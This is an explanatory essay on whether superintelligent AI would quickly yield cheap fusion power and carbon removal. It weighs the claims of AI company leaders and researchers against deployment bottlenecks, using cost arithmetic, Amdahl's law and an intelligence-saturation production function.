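# Would superintelligence bring cheap fusion and carbon capture? Technical capability and actual deployment

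## What does it mean to say that superintelligence would solve fusion or the climate?

Some leaders of AI companies expect future AI systems to solve engineering problems that people have failed to solve for decades. They often cite cheap fusion power and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air as examples. In a September 2024 essay, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" first among the "astounding triumphs" that he said "will eventually become commonplace", Capital Brief reported. Fixing the climate would take a great deal of physical work. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas stays in the air for centuries, so the planet keeps warming for roughly as long as people add more of it than they remove. To stop the warming, people would have to replace most of the power stations, furnaces, engines and boilers that burn these fuels, or capture the carbon dioxide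 from their exhaust, and then remove from the air whatever they could not avoid emitting.

An AI system could help with nearly all of this, but much of it consists of people paying for, permitting and building things. Writing in *MIT Technology Review* within days of Altman's essay, Temple (2024) objected that nobody is in a position to make such a promise, and that it rests on a misunderstanding of what kind of problem climate change is, since technical breakthroughs alone cannot solve it. The disagreement is partly about AI, but at least as much about the steps between a good design and a changed energy system.

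### What a superintelligence would be

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area. He counted social skills and wisdom among these areas, as well as creativity in science. He left open whether it would run on one computer, many computers or living tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which outdo any individual at some tasks but do far worse than a single brain at others, such as holding a conversation.

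Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, which matters for energy. A superintelligence in his sense would outdo the best negotiators, lawyers and project managers as well as the best physicists. It could therefore help persuade a planning board as well as design the technology, though skill at persuasion would not give it a vote on the board.

No existing system meets the definition, and observers disagree about how close the best ones come. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, published in November 2026, described superintelligence as hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for its arrival. It said present systems solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*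 (2026), which the nonprofit evaluator wrote after seeing Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with human researchers still in control. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Forecasts differ by more than a decade. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

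### Fusion power and carbon capture

Fusion power would make electricity from the kind of reaction that heats the sun. When the nuclei of two light atoms join, the products weigh slightly less than the two nuclei did apart, and the missing mass is released as energy. Existing nuclear stations do the reverse and split heavy nuclei, usually uranium. The easiest fusion reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius before enough of them collide hard enough to join. No solid wall can hold matter that hot, so engineers hold the fuel in place with magnetic fields or crush a small pellet of it so quickly, usually with lasers, that it fuses before it can fly apart. Most of the energy leaves as fast neutrons, which a thick surrounding layer absorbs and turns into heat. In most designs, a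 hot fluid then drives a turbine and generator, as in a coal station. Experimenters have produced fusion reactions for decades, but nobody has built a plant that sells electricity from them.

Carbon capture means separating carbon dioxide from other gases, either in the exhaust of a power station or factory (point-source capture) or in ordinary air (direct air capture). In point-source capture, the exhaust typically passes through a liquid that binds carbon dioxide, and the operator then heats the liquid to release the gas in nearly pure form. Direct air capture performs a similar separation, but carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 percent of the molecules in air, compared with around 12 percent in the exhaust of a coal station. A machine that works on air therefore has to handle roughly 300 times as much gas to collect a tonne of carbon dioxide. However, direct air capture can reduce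 the carbon dioxide already in the air, no matter who emitted it or when, while point-source capture only prevents new emissions.

After either process, an operator still has to store the carbon dioxide. This usually means compressing it, sending it through a pipeline and injecting it into porous rock a kilometre or more underground, beneath a layer that it cannot pass through. Captured carbon dioxide that a firm sells to a maker of fizzy drinks is not stored, because it returns to the air when the customer opens the bottle. People will pay for electricity, but hardly anyone has a use for carbon dioxide under the ground, so somebody has to pay for a benefit that everybody shares.

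### One imagined plant, from design to use

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has proposed terms for the steps between an idea and its effect. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he uses "implementation capacity" for the ability to "design, develop, produce, deploy, and adapt complex systems at scale". He defines each of these five stages in *The Platform* and says that they overlap. A fusion plant is a good test of this scheme because it needs so many different people, though *The Platform* does not discuss fusion.

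For Drexler, design means generating and evaluating alternatives, and it starts with deciding what the product is for. For the imagined fusion plant, an electricity company states how much power it wants, how steadily and at what price. Physicists and engineers then choose a way to confine the fuel and specify the magnets, the vessel and the layer that absorbs the neutrons. Nearly all of this is thought and computation, so a superintelligence could presumably take over most of it.

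Developing a fusion plant means building a prototype, running it, finding out what breaks and building it again. This requires an investor or a government to pay for the machine, technicians to run it, and a regulator to allow radioactive tritium on the site. Better simulation should reduce the number of rounds, but it probably can't eliminate them while engineers still lack measurements of how materials behave after years under fast neutrons. Even people who think superintelligence is close see a need for this kind of work. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported the view of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that models no longer lack intelligence and that the remaining gaps are domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Wang was speaking of AI in every field, but experimentation is much of what fusion developers do.

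Production, the making of physical products, requires magnet makers, steel forges and fuel suppliers to expand, which they will do only if they expect orders. Drexler points out that production systems are themselves products of such a workflow, so a new magnet factory needs its own design, development and construction before it can supply the plant. He expects AI to help by designing specialised machines that are faster and cheaper than robots, and mentions an assembly machine that can make more than 300 million units of a single product a year. A few thousand large fusion plants could generate as much electricity as the world now uses, so such a machine would not suit whole plants, though it might suit some of their parts.

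Deployment, the application of the system in the real world, involves the most people and organisations. A utility has to order the plant, and banks have to lend it the money. A regulator must license the plant, a local authority must approve the site, and the grid operator must find room for the connection. Construction firms need welders, and neighbours may go to court to stop the plant. Drexler thinks that humans could provide direction at this stage while AI does most of the work, such as transport, assembly and setup. But most of the steps above are decisions, and the people entitled to make them can be slow however fast AI completes those tasks.

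Adaptation means modifying the system based on experience. The operator reports faults, the manufacturer changes the next plant, and the regulator revises rules it wrote before any plant had run. Much of the fall in a technology's cost tends to come from this process.

Drexler is optimistic about the whole sequence. He expects that bottlenecks "will often be broken", because AI can replace entire processes and bypass inflexible organisations. But in his essays "AI can" is shorthand for what AI can eventually do, and he treats timing as secondary. His essays are therefore useful for identifying what has to happen, but a poor guide to how long it would take.

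### Capability, deployment and cost

A technology's capability is what it can do when people build it and run it as designed. Deployment means building and using the technology at a scale large enough to affect the problem, which for the climate takes more than the first plant on the grid. Implementation barriers are the things besides missing technical knowledge that stop or slow deployment, such as cost, permits, supply chains, opposition or the lack of a buyer.

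A low-friction solution spreads without a large political effort because few people have to pay for it, approve it or change their habits. If an AI system wrote a better control program for existing wind turbines, for example, their owners could install it and hardly anyone else would have to agree. Fusion is a mixed case because households would not have to change anything, but financing, licensing and building the plants would take a great deal of effort.

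One measure of how cheap electricity is is its levelized cost, the average cost of a unit over a plant's life, including construction, finance, fuel and operation. To calculate it, an analyst adds up the plant's yearly costs and its yearly output, discounting both so that later years count for less, and divides total costs by total output. Discounting matters a good deal for plants that are expensive to build and cheap to run, as fusion plants would probably be. For example, a hypothetical one-gigawatt plant might cost $6 billion, run 90 percent of the time for 40 years and have no other expenses. If its owner can raise money at 4 percent, the electricity costs about $38 per megawatt-hour. At 8 percent, electricity from the same plant costs about $64 per megawatt-hour.

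The experience rate is the percentage by which a technology's unit cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. With a rate *r*, the cost of unit number *n* is the cost of the first unit multiplied by (1 − *r*) to the power log₂ *n*. As an illustration, not a forecast for fusion, if the first unit costs 100 and the rate is 20 percent, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the 1,024th about 11. Some products have followed this pattern, but the next one may not. Where the pattern holds, the thousandth plant is cheap only because customers bought the expensive early ones. A superintelligence might learn from simulation some of what manufacturers otherwise learn by building, which would lower the cost of the first plants. How much it could learn this way is an open question.

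### Three claims in one sentence

When people predict that superintelligence will solve fusion, they usually treat three claims as one: that it would find a workable design, that the design would be cheap, and that companies and governments would build it widely and soon. Some of these could be true and others false. A reactor might work perfectly but produce electricity at ten times the market price, or have a low projected cost but spend fifteen years waiting for licences, magnets and a lender. The claims also need different evidence. Physics and experiment can show whether a design works, but its cost also depends on wages, interest rates and materials, and whether that cost is cheap depends on what competing sources charge. The speed of building depends on institutions that reactor designers don't control. Bostrom made a similar point about computer hardware when he observed that a study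 of physical feasibility can at best show what will happen if people want it to, but not when.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical essay that circulated as a draft before peer review, also treats these matters separately. It grants that an AI system somewhat better than humans might find a solution to climate change that is relatively cheap and relatively easy to implement in time. But it sees "a significant chance" that this will not happen, mainly because such problems involve many parties who habitually follow their own short-term interest and would have to act differently. That is a good reason to doubt that solutions would be built widely and soon, but little reason to doubt that AI could design them, since a reactor design can be sound whether or not anybody changes their behaviour. The essay also fairly complains that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman ability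 would lead to the promised results, though a missing explanation is only weak evidence that none exists.

Keeping the claims separate also helps people avoid overestimating the chance that all of them are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 90 percent chance to a workable design, a 60 percent chance that a workable design would be cheap, and a 50 percent chance that a cheap, workable design would spread widely within the period that matters. The chance of all three is then 27 percent, although the person feels nearly sure that AI will "solve fusion". An optimist can reply that the later figures should be higher, because the system that found the design would also help to cut its cost and plan its construction. That may well be right, and much of the disagreement is about this point.

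Careful sceptics mostly dispute the word "soon". The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the strongest sceptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of change but not its general direction. He distinguishes the belief that superintelligence is imminent from the further belief that it would transform the world very shortly after arriving, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Altman's "eventually" is compatible with a new energy system replacing the old one in 2045 or in 2070. That difference matters more than it would for many inventions, because carbon dioxide accumulates. People now emit around 40 billion tonnes of it a year, and if emissions stayed at that level until the new system arrived, the later date would leave an extra 1,000 billion tonnes to deal with.

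## Why might superintelligence find cheap engineering solutions quickly?

The people who expect AI to deliver cheap fusion and carbon removal have mostly made their case in essays and interviews, without setting it out step by step. Written as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Cheap fusion power and cheap carbon removal are physically possible.
2. What is missing is mainly research talent.
3. AI can supply that talent in huge quantity and at high speed.
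4. Better designs will lower costs enough for people to adopt them.

If all four are true, both technologies should arrive fairly soon after superintelligence does.

Hardly anyone disputes that fusion and carbon removal can work, and a few companies already take carbon dioxide out of the air. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that cheap versions are possible. No known law of physics rules them out or guarantees them. A superintelligence might search through every design for a fusion plant and find that even the best one is expensive, because it needs a large vessel that can survive years of fast neutrons.

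### Who holds which version

Sam Altman makes the broadest claim with the least argument. *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) argued that deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, improves predictably with more resources, and that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from that essay would be late 2032. The essay listed fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics as coming triumphs, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* noted.

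In a later essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He regards these two as the basic limits on human progress, so he thinks that having plenty of both, with good governance, would make almost anything else possible. He imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year, or even in a month. He also partly answers the objection that research alone builds nothing. If people made the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots. He presents this only as a possibility, and he doesn't estimate how long the first million would take to make.

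Altman also expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity that runs it, so his plan partly depends on the cheap energy it would produce. This is probably not a serious problem. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which costs a small fraction of a cent at ordinary prices. Research systems that work on a problem for days use far more, but their electricity could still cost much less than the salaries of the scientists they would assist or replace.

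Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has held a version of this view since he founded the company. He recalled at Stanford that he pitched investors in 2010 on solving intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He now predicts "radical abundance", but only after a turbulent transition of about a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Hassabis is more specific than Altman about which problems to attack. In *The future of intelligence* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he focused on "root node" problems, whose solutions open up many others. His main example of success is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He said he would next "love to do a room temperature superconductor and better batteries", and that DeepMind was also working on fusion. Superconductors carry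 current without resistance, but the ones in use have to be kept very cold. A room-temperature one might simplify the magnets in a fusion plant, though someone would still have to turn the material into wire that a factory could make by the kilometre.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most explicit argument about quantity. They write that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, and they estimate the growth of AI research effort from two trends. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of systems of a given ability that each unit of computing power can run grows about 10-fold. Together, these trends make the "AI population" grow about 25-fold a year.

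Suppose that AI systems one day do as much research as people do. Call each contribution 1, so the total is 2. A year later people contribute 1.04 and AI systems 25, so the total has grown thirteenfold, compared with 4 percent growth without AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that growth of this kind would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They consider 25 a low estimate because it counts only additional systems, not smarter ones. But the estimate depends on current trends lasting until AI matches human researchers and for some time afterwards. Thirteen times the labour would yield less than thirteen times the discoveries, since many of the new researchers would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments.

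MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by compressing the last century into a decade, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. But the bomb took a vast industrial effort as well as physics. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took about two years to build. In the compressed history they would go up in ten weeks, which more physicists would not have achieved. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an uneven speed-up, with the most progress in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

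### Amodei's evidence that discovery responds to intelligence

None of this shows that a lack of talent is what holds research back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, makes the most careful attempt to show it in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if whoever did it were smarter.

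The AI he has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That is somewhat less than superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, but one million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, more than the roughly nine million full-time researchers in the world in 2018.

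Amodei argues that returns to intelligence are high in biology. In his view a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and most of them are tools for measuring or altering living things. He gives three reasons for thinking that smarter researchers would make such discoveries faster:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
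- Many of them could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- The successful projects were often cheap, or afterthoughts that nobody considered promising, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

He adds that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that AI could speed up the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

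This evidence is reasonable but not strong. Amodei's examples are famous discoveries, which leaves out the brilliant people who searched for years and found nothing. People who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and better students. The CRISPR delay was only partly a failure of insight, since biologists had to read the genomes of many bacteria and viruses before they could work out what the system did. Still, it's hard to believe that a few million excellent biologists wouldn't speed up discovery.

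### Does the evidence carry over to large engineering?

Amodei mentions energy as one of many applications of AI but concentrates on other subjects. He doesn't claim that his argument extends to fusion, so that has to be judged separately.

His point about small numbers of discoverers fits the early history of fusion well enough. Around 1950, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm proposed the tokamak, the ring-shaped magnetic device that most fusion researchers still use, and Lyman Spitzer thought of its main rival, the stellarator. Since then, thousands of people have worked mostly on building machines, measuring what the hot fuel does in them and building better ones. A superintelligence might well think of a better device than the tokamak. It would then be roughly where Sakharov and Tamm were, with the building and testing still ahead, though it would have far better simulations.

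People were also slow to use some discoveries in fusion, but sometimes for a different reason. Biologists had overlooked the possibility of gene editing, whereas physicists realized soon after discovering high-temperature superconductors in 1986 that these could make stronger magnets. The delay came because manufacturers needed decades to learn how to produce the brittle material as long, uniform tape at a tolerable price. Better ideas about manufacturing would presumably have shortened this delay.

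Amodei's point about cheap projects applies least well to fusion. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will cost more than 20 billion euros. The parts of a fusion plant also have to work together, so engineers can't perfect the magnets, the vessel and the neutron-absorbing layer separately and expect the plant to run. Much of the work must happen in sequence, whereas Amodei's estimate for biology relies on doing many things in parallel.

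Carbon capture is closer to his examples, at least in its chemistry. A small laboratory can make a new material that binds carbon dioxide and test it within days, and thousands of laboratories could test different materials at once. AI therefore seems more likely to find a cheap, overlooked material than a cheap, overlooked design for a power plant. But the material is only part of the cost of capture. An operator also has to pay to move the air, heat the material and store the gas.

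### Would better designs win adoption?

Amodei discusses climate change in one paragraph of his section on poor countries. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and thinks it will probably give people the means to make mitigation "far less costly and disruptive", "rendering many of the objections moot". He is therefore also making a political prediction, that many people who oppose climate policy because of what it costs them would stop if it cost them little. That is plausible for objections to fuel taxes or expensive heating, but less so for objections to a reactor or a carbon dioxide pipeline near somebody's house.

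Amodei's own remarks on deployment also weaken the analogy with medicine. He calls biomedicine unique because people generally do use new drugs once they exist. He also writes that individuals tend to adopt health and consumer technologies, while the technologies that are truly hampered, "like nuclear power, tend to be collective political decisions". In this respect, a fusion plant looks much more like a nuclear power station than a drug. Amodei also says that technology isn't the only thing restricting progress on climate change, so he is consistent, but he doesn't claim that "far less costly" means "solved". A reply to his essay, Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreed with much of it but expected slower progress, arguing that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions are stronger constraints than he thinks.

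### Atomically precise manufacturing

An optimist can go much further than Amodei. AI systems might keep improving well past the level of a Nobel Prize winner and then invent a new way of making things, which would cut the cost of every other invention. The usual candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products by controlling where each molecule bonds. If it worked as its advocates hope, it would be relevant to all four premises.

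Eric Drexler has argued for this technology for decades. In *Is Climate Change a Manufacturing Problem?* (2013), he compared it to electronics. A computer uses billions of nanoscale devices to arrange bits, and a desktop factory would use trillions to arrange atoms and molecules. In his *Knowledge Spreading* (2009), the machines stay in place, as on an assembly line, and repeat the same motion. The smallest join molecules into parts, and larger ones join those into bigger parts until the product is finished. He also rejected the popular picture of tiny robots that swarm and eat everything, although his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had warned of runaway self-copying machines.

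On this account, the products would be cheap because their inputs are cheap. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* estimated that energy would cost about a dollar per kilogram of product and that the raw materials, which are ordinary bulk chemicals, would cost tens of cents per kilogram. The factory would also be cheap if it could make another factory. The Nanofactory Collaboration has pursued a design that uses the same sort of diamond-like components that the factory would produce.

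In Drexler's climate plan, these factories would make rolls of tough solar film to cover roads and roofs, along with efficient machines to collect, compress and store carbon dioxide. He calculated in 2009 that solar cells covering a corner of Texas could supply 3 terawatts, enough to remove all the excess carbon from the atmosphere in ten years.

A rough check suggests that his figure is possible but very demanding. Three terawatts is not far below the world's current average electricity output, and over ten years it comes to about 263,000 terawatt-hours. The air now holds about 1,100 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than before the Industrial Revolution, so there would be roughly 240 kilowatt-hours to remove each extra tonne. The theoretical minimum for separating carbon dioxide from air is about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so the machines could use no more than about twice the minimum,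 including the energy for compression. They would also have to remove more than 1,100 billion tonnes, because the oceans release some of the carbon dioxide they have absorbed as its level in the air falls.

The most striking cost figure comes from Robert Freitas, a researcher best known for Freitas's work on medical nanorobots. He has estimated that such technology could capture carbon dioxide for about $0.08 per tonne. Some arithmetic, which is illustrative and not his, shows what has to be true for a figure like that to hold:

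- **Electricity.** Even a perfect machine needs about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so if power were the only expense it could cost at most 67 cents per megawatt-hour. The imaginary plant in the previous section produced power at $38 with cheap finance.
- **Solar film.** A square metre in a sunny place might yield 15 megawatt-hours over 30 years. At 67 cents each these are worth $10, which has to pay for the film, the land, installation, maintenance and interest.
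- **Capture machines.** At about $1.30 per kilogram, using the Foresight Institute's figures, each kilogram of machine would have to capture at least 16 tonnes in its lifetime, even with free power.
- **Everything else.** Pipelines, wells, monitoring, wages and permits would have to cost almost nothing.

None of this breaks a law of physics. If solar film cost a dollar or two per square metre, the electricity price would not be absurd. But the figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that a machine nobody has built will make other machines for about the price of their raw materials. It is best read as an estimate of how low the cost might go if manufacturing were free.

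Several scientists doubt that such factories can exist. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. He argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need many "fingers" to control the atoms around the reaction, but that the fingers wouldn't fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule on a tool and bring it to the right spot, and cells already do something similar when they build proteins. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water, which limits what it can make. Drexler's designs don't use water, which avoids that limit but also makes living cells only partial evidence that the designs would work.

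Other critics point to heat and friction. Atoms at room temperature jostle constantly, which could shake a tool out of position, and small parts have a lot of surface for their size, so they may stick or waste energy. Drexler dismissed these worries in 2009 as "mundane misconceptions". In his technical work, he proposes building with very stiff materials such as diamond, so that the jostling moves a tool by less than the width of an atom. Experimenters have moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but nobody has built anything close to a factory, so both sides have to rely on calculation. The US National Academies' assessment, which Drexler has called favourable, recommended funding experiments but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of these systems.

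Progress has been slow. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the first comprehensive description of a development path leading directly to a working nanofactory appeared only in 2025. Optimists can attribute this to a shortage of talent and argue that a superintelligence would do in months what a handful of enthusiasts could not do in decades. They may be right, but a superintelligence might also find that Smalley's objections about the chemistry were correct.

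A working design also would not guarantee that anyone built the factory. Drexler wrote in 2013 that the greatest challenges were "institutional and informational", not technical. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) includes the argument that existing manufacturers could hardly be expected to fund a product with no economic value to them.

### What AI research systems have achieved

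In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if many turn out to be wrong or trivial, a single system has produced original research in bulk, which many people thought was far off a few years ago. This supports the premise that AI can supply research talent.

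AI progress in mathematics is weak evidence about hardware, mainly because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches, discard the failures and learn from the results. Engineers often have no check that is as quick and certain. To find out whether a steel will last ten years under fast neutrons, they have to irradiate some of it. They also need materials, and a sound design can still fail because of a bad weld. The parts of fusion research that most resemble mathematics, such as finding better magnet shapes by simulation, should benefit first, although the accuracy of a simulation is limited by the measurements it is based on.

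AlphaFold is somewhat better evidence, because proteins are physical objects and people can test its predictions. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, though with a narrow tool in a narrow domain. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. No comparable archive exists for materials inside a working fusion plant, because nobody has ever built such a plant.

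AI systems have had more trouble with open-ended research, even when it needs no hardware. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. With only two cases and systems that are improving quickly, this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Better evidence for the optimists would be an AI-designed physical device, such as a magnet or a capture machine, that worked more cheaply than its rivals after only one or two prototypes.

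## What would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful?

Amodei argues that once intelligence is plentiful, some other input becomes the limiting factor, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by recruiting more pilots. He lists five such factors, though he calls the list a guess. Most of his examples come from science, but engineers face all five.

The most obvious limit is the speed of physical processes. Engineers normally judge concrete by its strength 28 days after pouring, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. Amodei says that hardware and materials science have fixed speeds of this kind, and that experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Ten 28-day tests in sequence take about nine months, however quickly someone interprets the results.

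Researchers can also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Likewise, an engineer who wants to store carbon dioxide under a particular field can't deduce from theory how porous the rock is, so someone has to survey the site and drill to find out.

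Amodei's third factor is intrinsic complexity, by which he means that some systems are chaotic. Tiny errors in measuring them grow into large errors in prediction. Suppose the error in a wind farm forecast doubles every day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. But engineers can often manage without such predictions. For example, an aircraft's controls keep it level without a forecast of each gust.

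Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei names nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as technologies that work well but have had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. Concorde flew passengers for 27 years, but for decades US rules banned civil supersonic flight over land, mainly because of the noise. Amodei adds that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get round such obstacles.

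Physical laws are absolute, but technology can be far from the limits they set. One of Amodei's examples is the minimum energy that a computer must use to erase a bit of information. In a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader estimated that a common AI chip used about ten million times that minimum, so this limit will not hold back chip designers for a long time.

### Which limits loosen with time?

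Amodei expects several of these limits to constrain progress heavily at first, then less as intelligence makes it easier to work around them. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, physicists might build a bigger accelerator, and governments might improve the clinical trial system. Builders already work around a delay on a small scale when they estimate the 28-day strength of concrete from samples crushed after seven days.

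Some LessWrong readers thought Amodei still gave too much weight to bottlenecks. One asked how anybody could be confident that most of them couldn't be sped up or avoided, when AI systems would put more intellectual labour into a problem than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Another thought human-like robots could carry out physical experiments at least ten times faster than people. Amodei anticipates part of this in a footnote to his essay, where he accepts that AI will probably build smarter AI but expects factors other than intelligence to limit the effect.

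The readers are right that nobody can list every way round a bottleneck in advance. But most of Amodei's own examples of limits loosening need new equipment or new rules, which people have to build or pass under the old limits. A better particle accelerator, for example, would remove a shortage of data only after years of tunnelling. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly the limits would loosen, and neither side offers a measurement of that.

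### A project schedule

Suppose a project needs 5 years of design, 6 years of building and testing, and 4 years of licensing, one after the other, for a total of 15 years. If AI makes design 100 times faster, that stage takes about 18 days. The project still takes 10.05 years because the other stages take as long as before, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast overall.

This is Amdahl's law in computer science. If a stage takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here *p* is one third, so even instant design would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

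The result changes if better design also shortens building and testing. Suppose those 6 years consist of three 2-year prototypes, and a superintelligence gets the machine right on the first attempt. The table adds that change, and then a regulator who works twice as fast. All the numbers are invented.

| Change (each row keeps the ones above it) | Design | Building and testing | Licensing | Total years | Speed-up |
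|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Design 100 times faster | 0.05 | 6 | 4 | 10.05 | 1.5 |
| One prototype instead of three | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 6.05 | 2.5 |
| Licensing twice as fast | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4.05 | 3.7 |

Avoiding two prototypes saves 4 years, nearly as much as making the design work almost instant. A tenfold speed-up, which Amodei expects for discoveries in biology, would require the project to fit building, testing and licensing into less than a year and a half.

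The example is a little unfair to the optimists, because the stages of real projects overlap and AI could design a hundred different machines in those 18 days, giving people many more designs to choose from. But each machine would still take ten years, and running a hundred projects at once would require a hundred times as many construction crews.

### The intelligence-saturation model

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy rather than one project's schedule. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still fail to reach some balls because his arms and legs move only so fast. Each increase in intelligence helps the player less, until his body sets the limit.

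Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper, turn this into a production function, which is a formula for how much an economy produces from given inputs:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output. P is the physical input, which people and machines produce by acting on the world, and I is the intelligence input, which people and AI systems produce by work that needs no physical presence. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the physical input. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, such as one pilot per plane, and if it is very high, they are almost interchangeable.

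The model makes several assumptions:

- Doubling both inputs doubles output.
- The elasticity stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes.
- AI grows much faster than anything physical. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while industrial robots took thirty years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.
- Physical and intelligence inputs are complements, meaning that the elasticity is below 1. They use 0.6.

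For example, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI/(P + I). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. If intelligence increases tenfold while physical capacity stays at 1, output rises to 20/11, or about 1.8. A hundredfold increase raises output to about 1.98, and it stays below 2 however much intelligence increases.

The result reverses if intelligence can substitute for physical inputs well enough. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1. At or above it, output has no ceiling, even though physical capacity stays fixed:

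| Intelligence | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

Even where there is a ceiling, it may be high. Kording and Marinescu give the physical input a weight of only 0.2. With that weight, their elasticity of 0.6, and both inputs again starting at 1, the ceiling is about 11 rather than 2. They picked the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages, so 11 isn't a forecast, but it shows that output can increase enormously before it saturates. The ceiling also rises in proportion to physical capacity. If that capacity grew by 3.4 percent a year, as US capital did between 1987 and 2024, the ceiling would double in about 21 years.

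### Can intelligence replace physical inputs?

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured the elasticity that determines the answer, which is how easily intelligence can substitute for physical inputs. They borrow their figure from studies of how easily American manufacturers can swap machines for workers, treating machines as the physical input and workers as the intelligence input. The analogy is rough because factory workers supply muscle as well as judgement.

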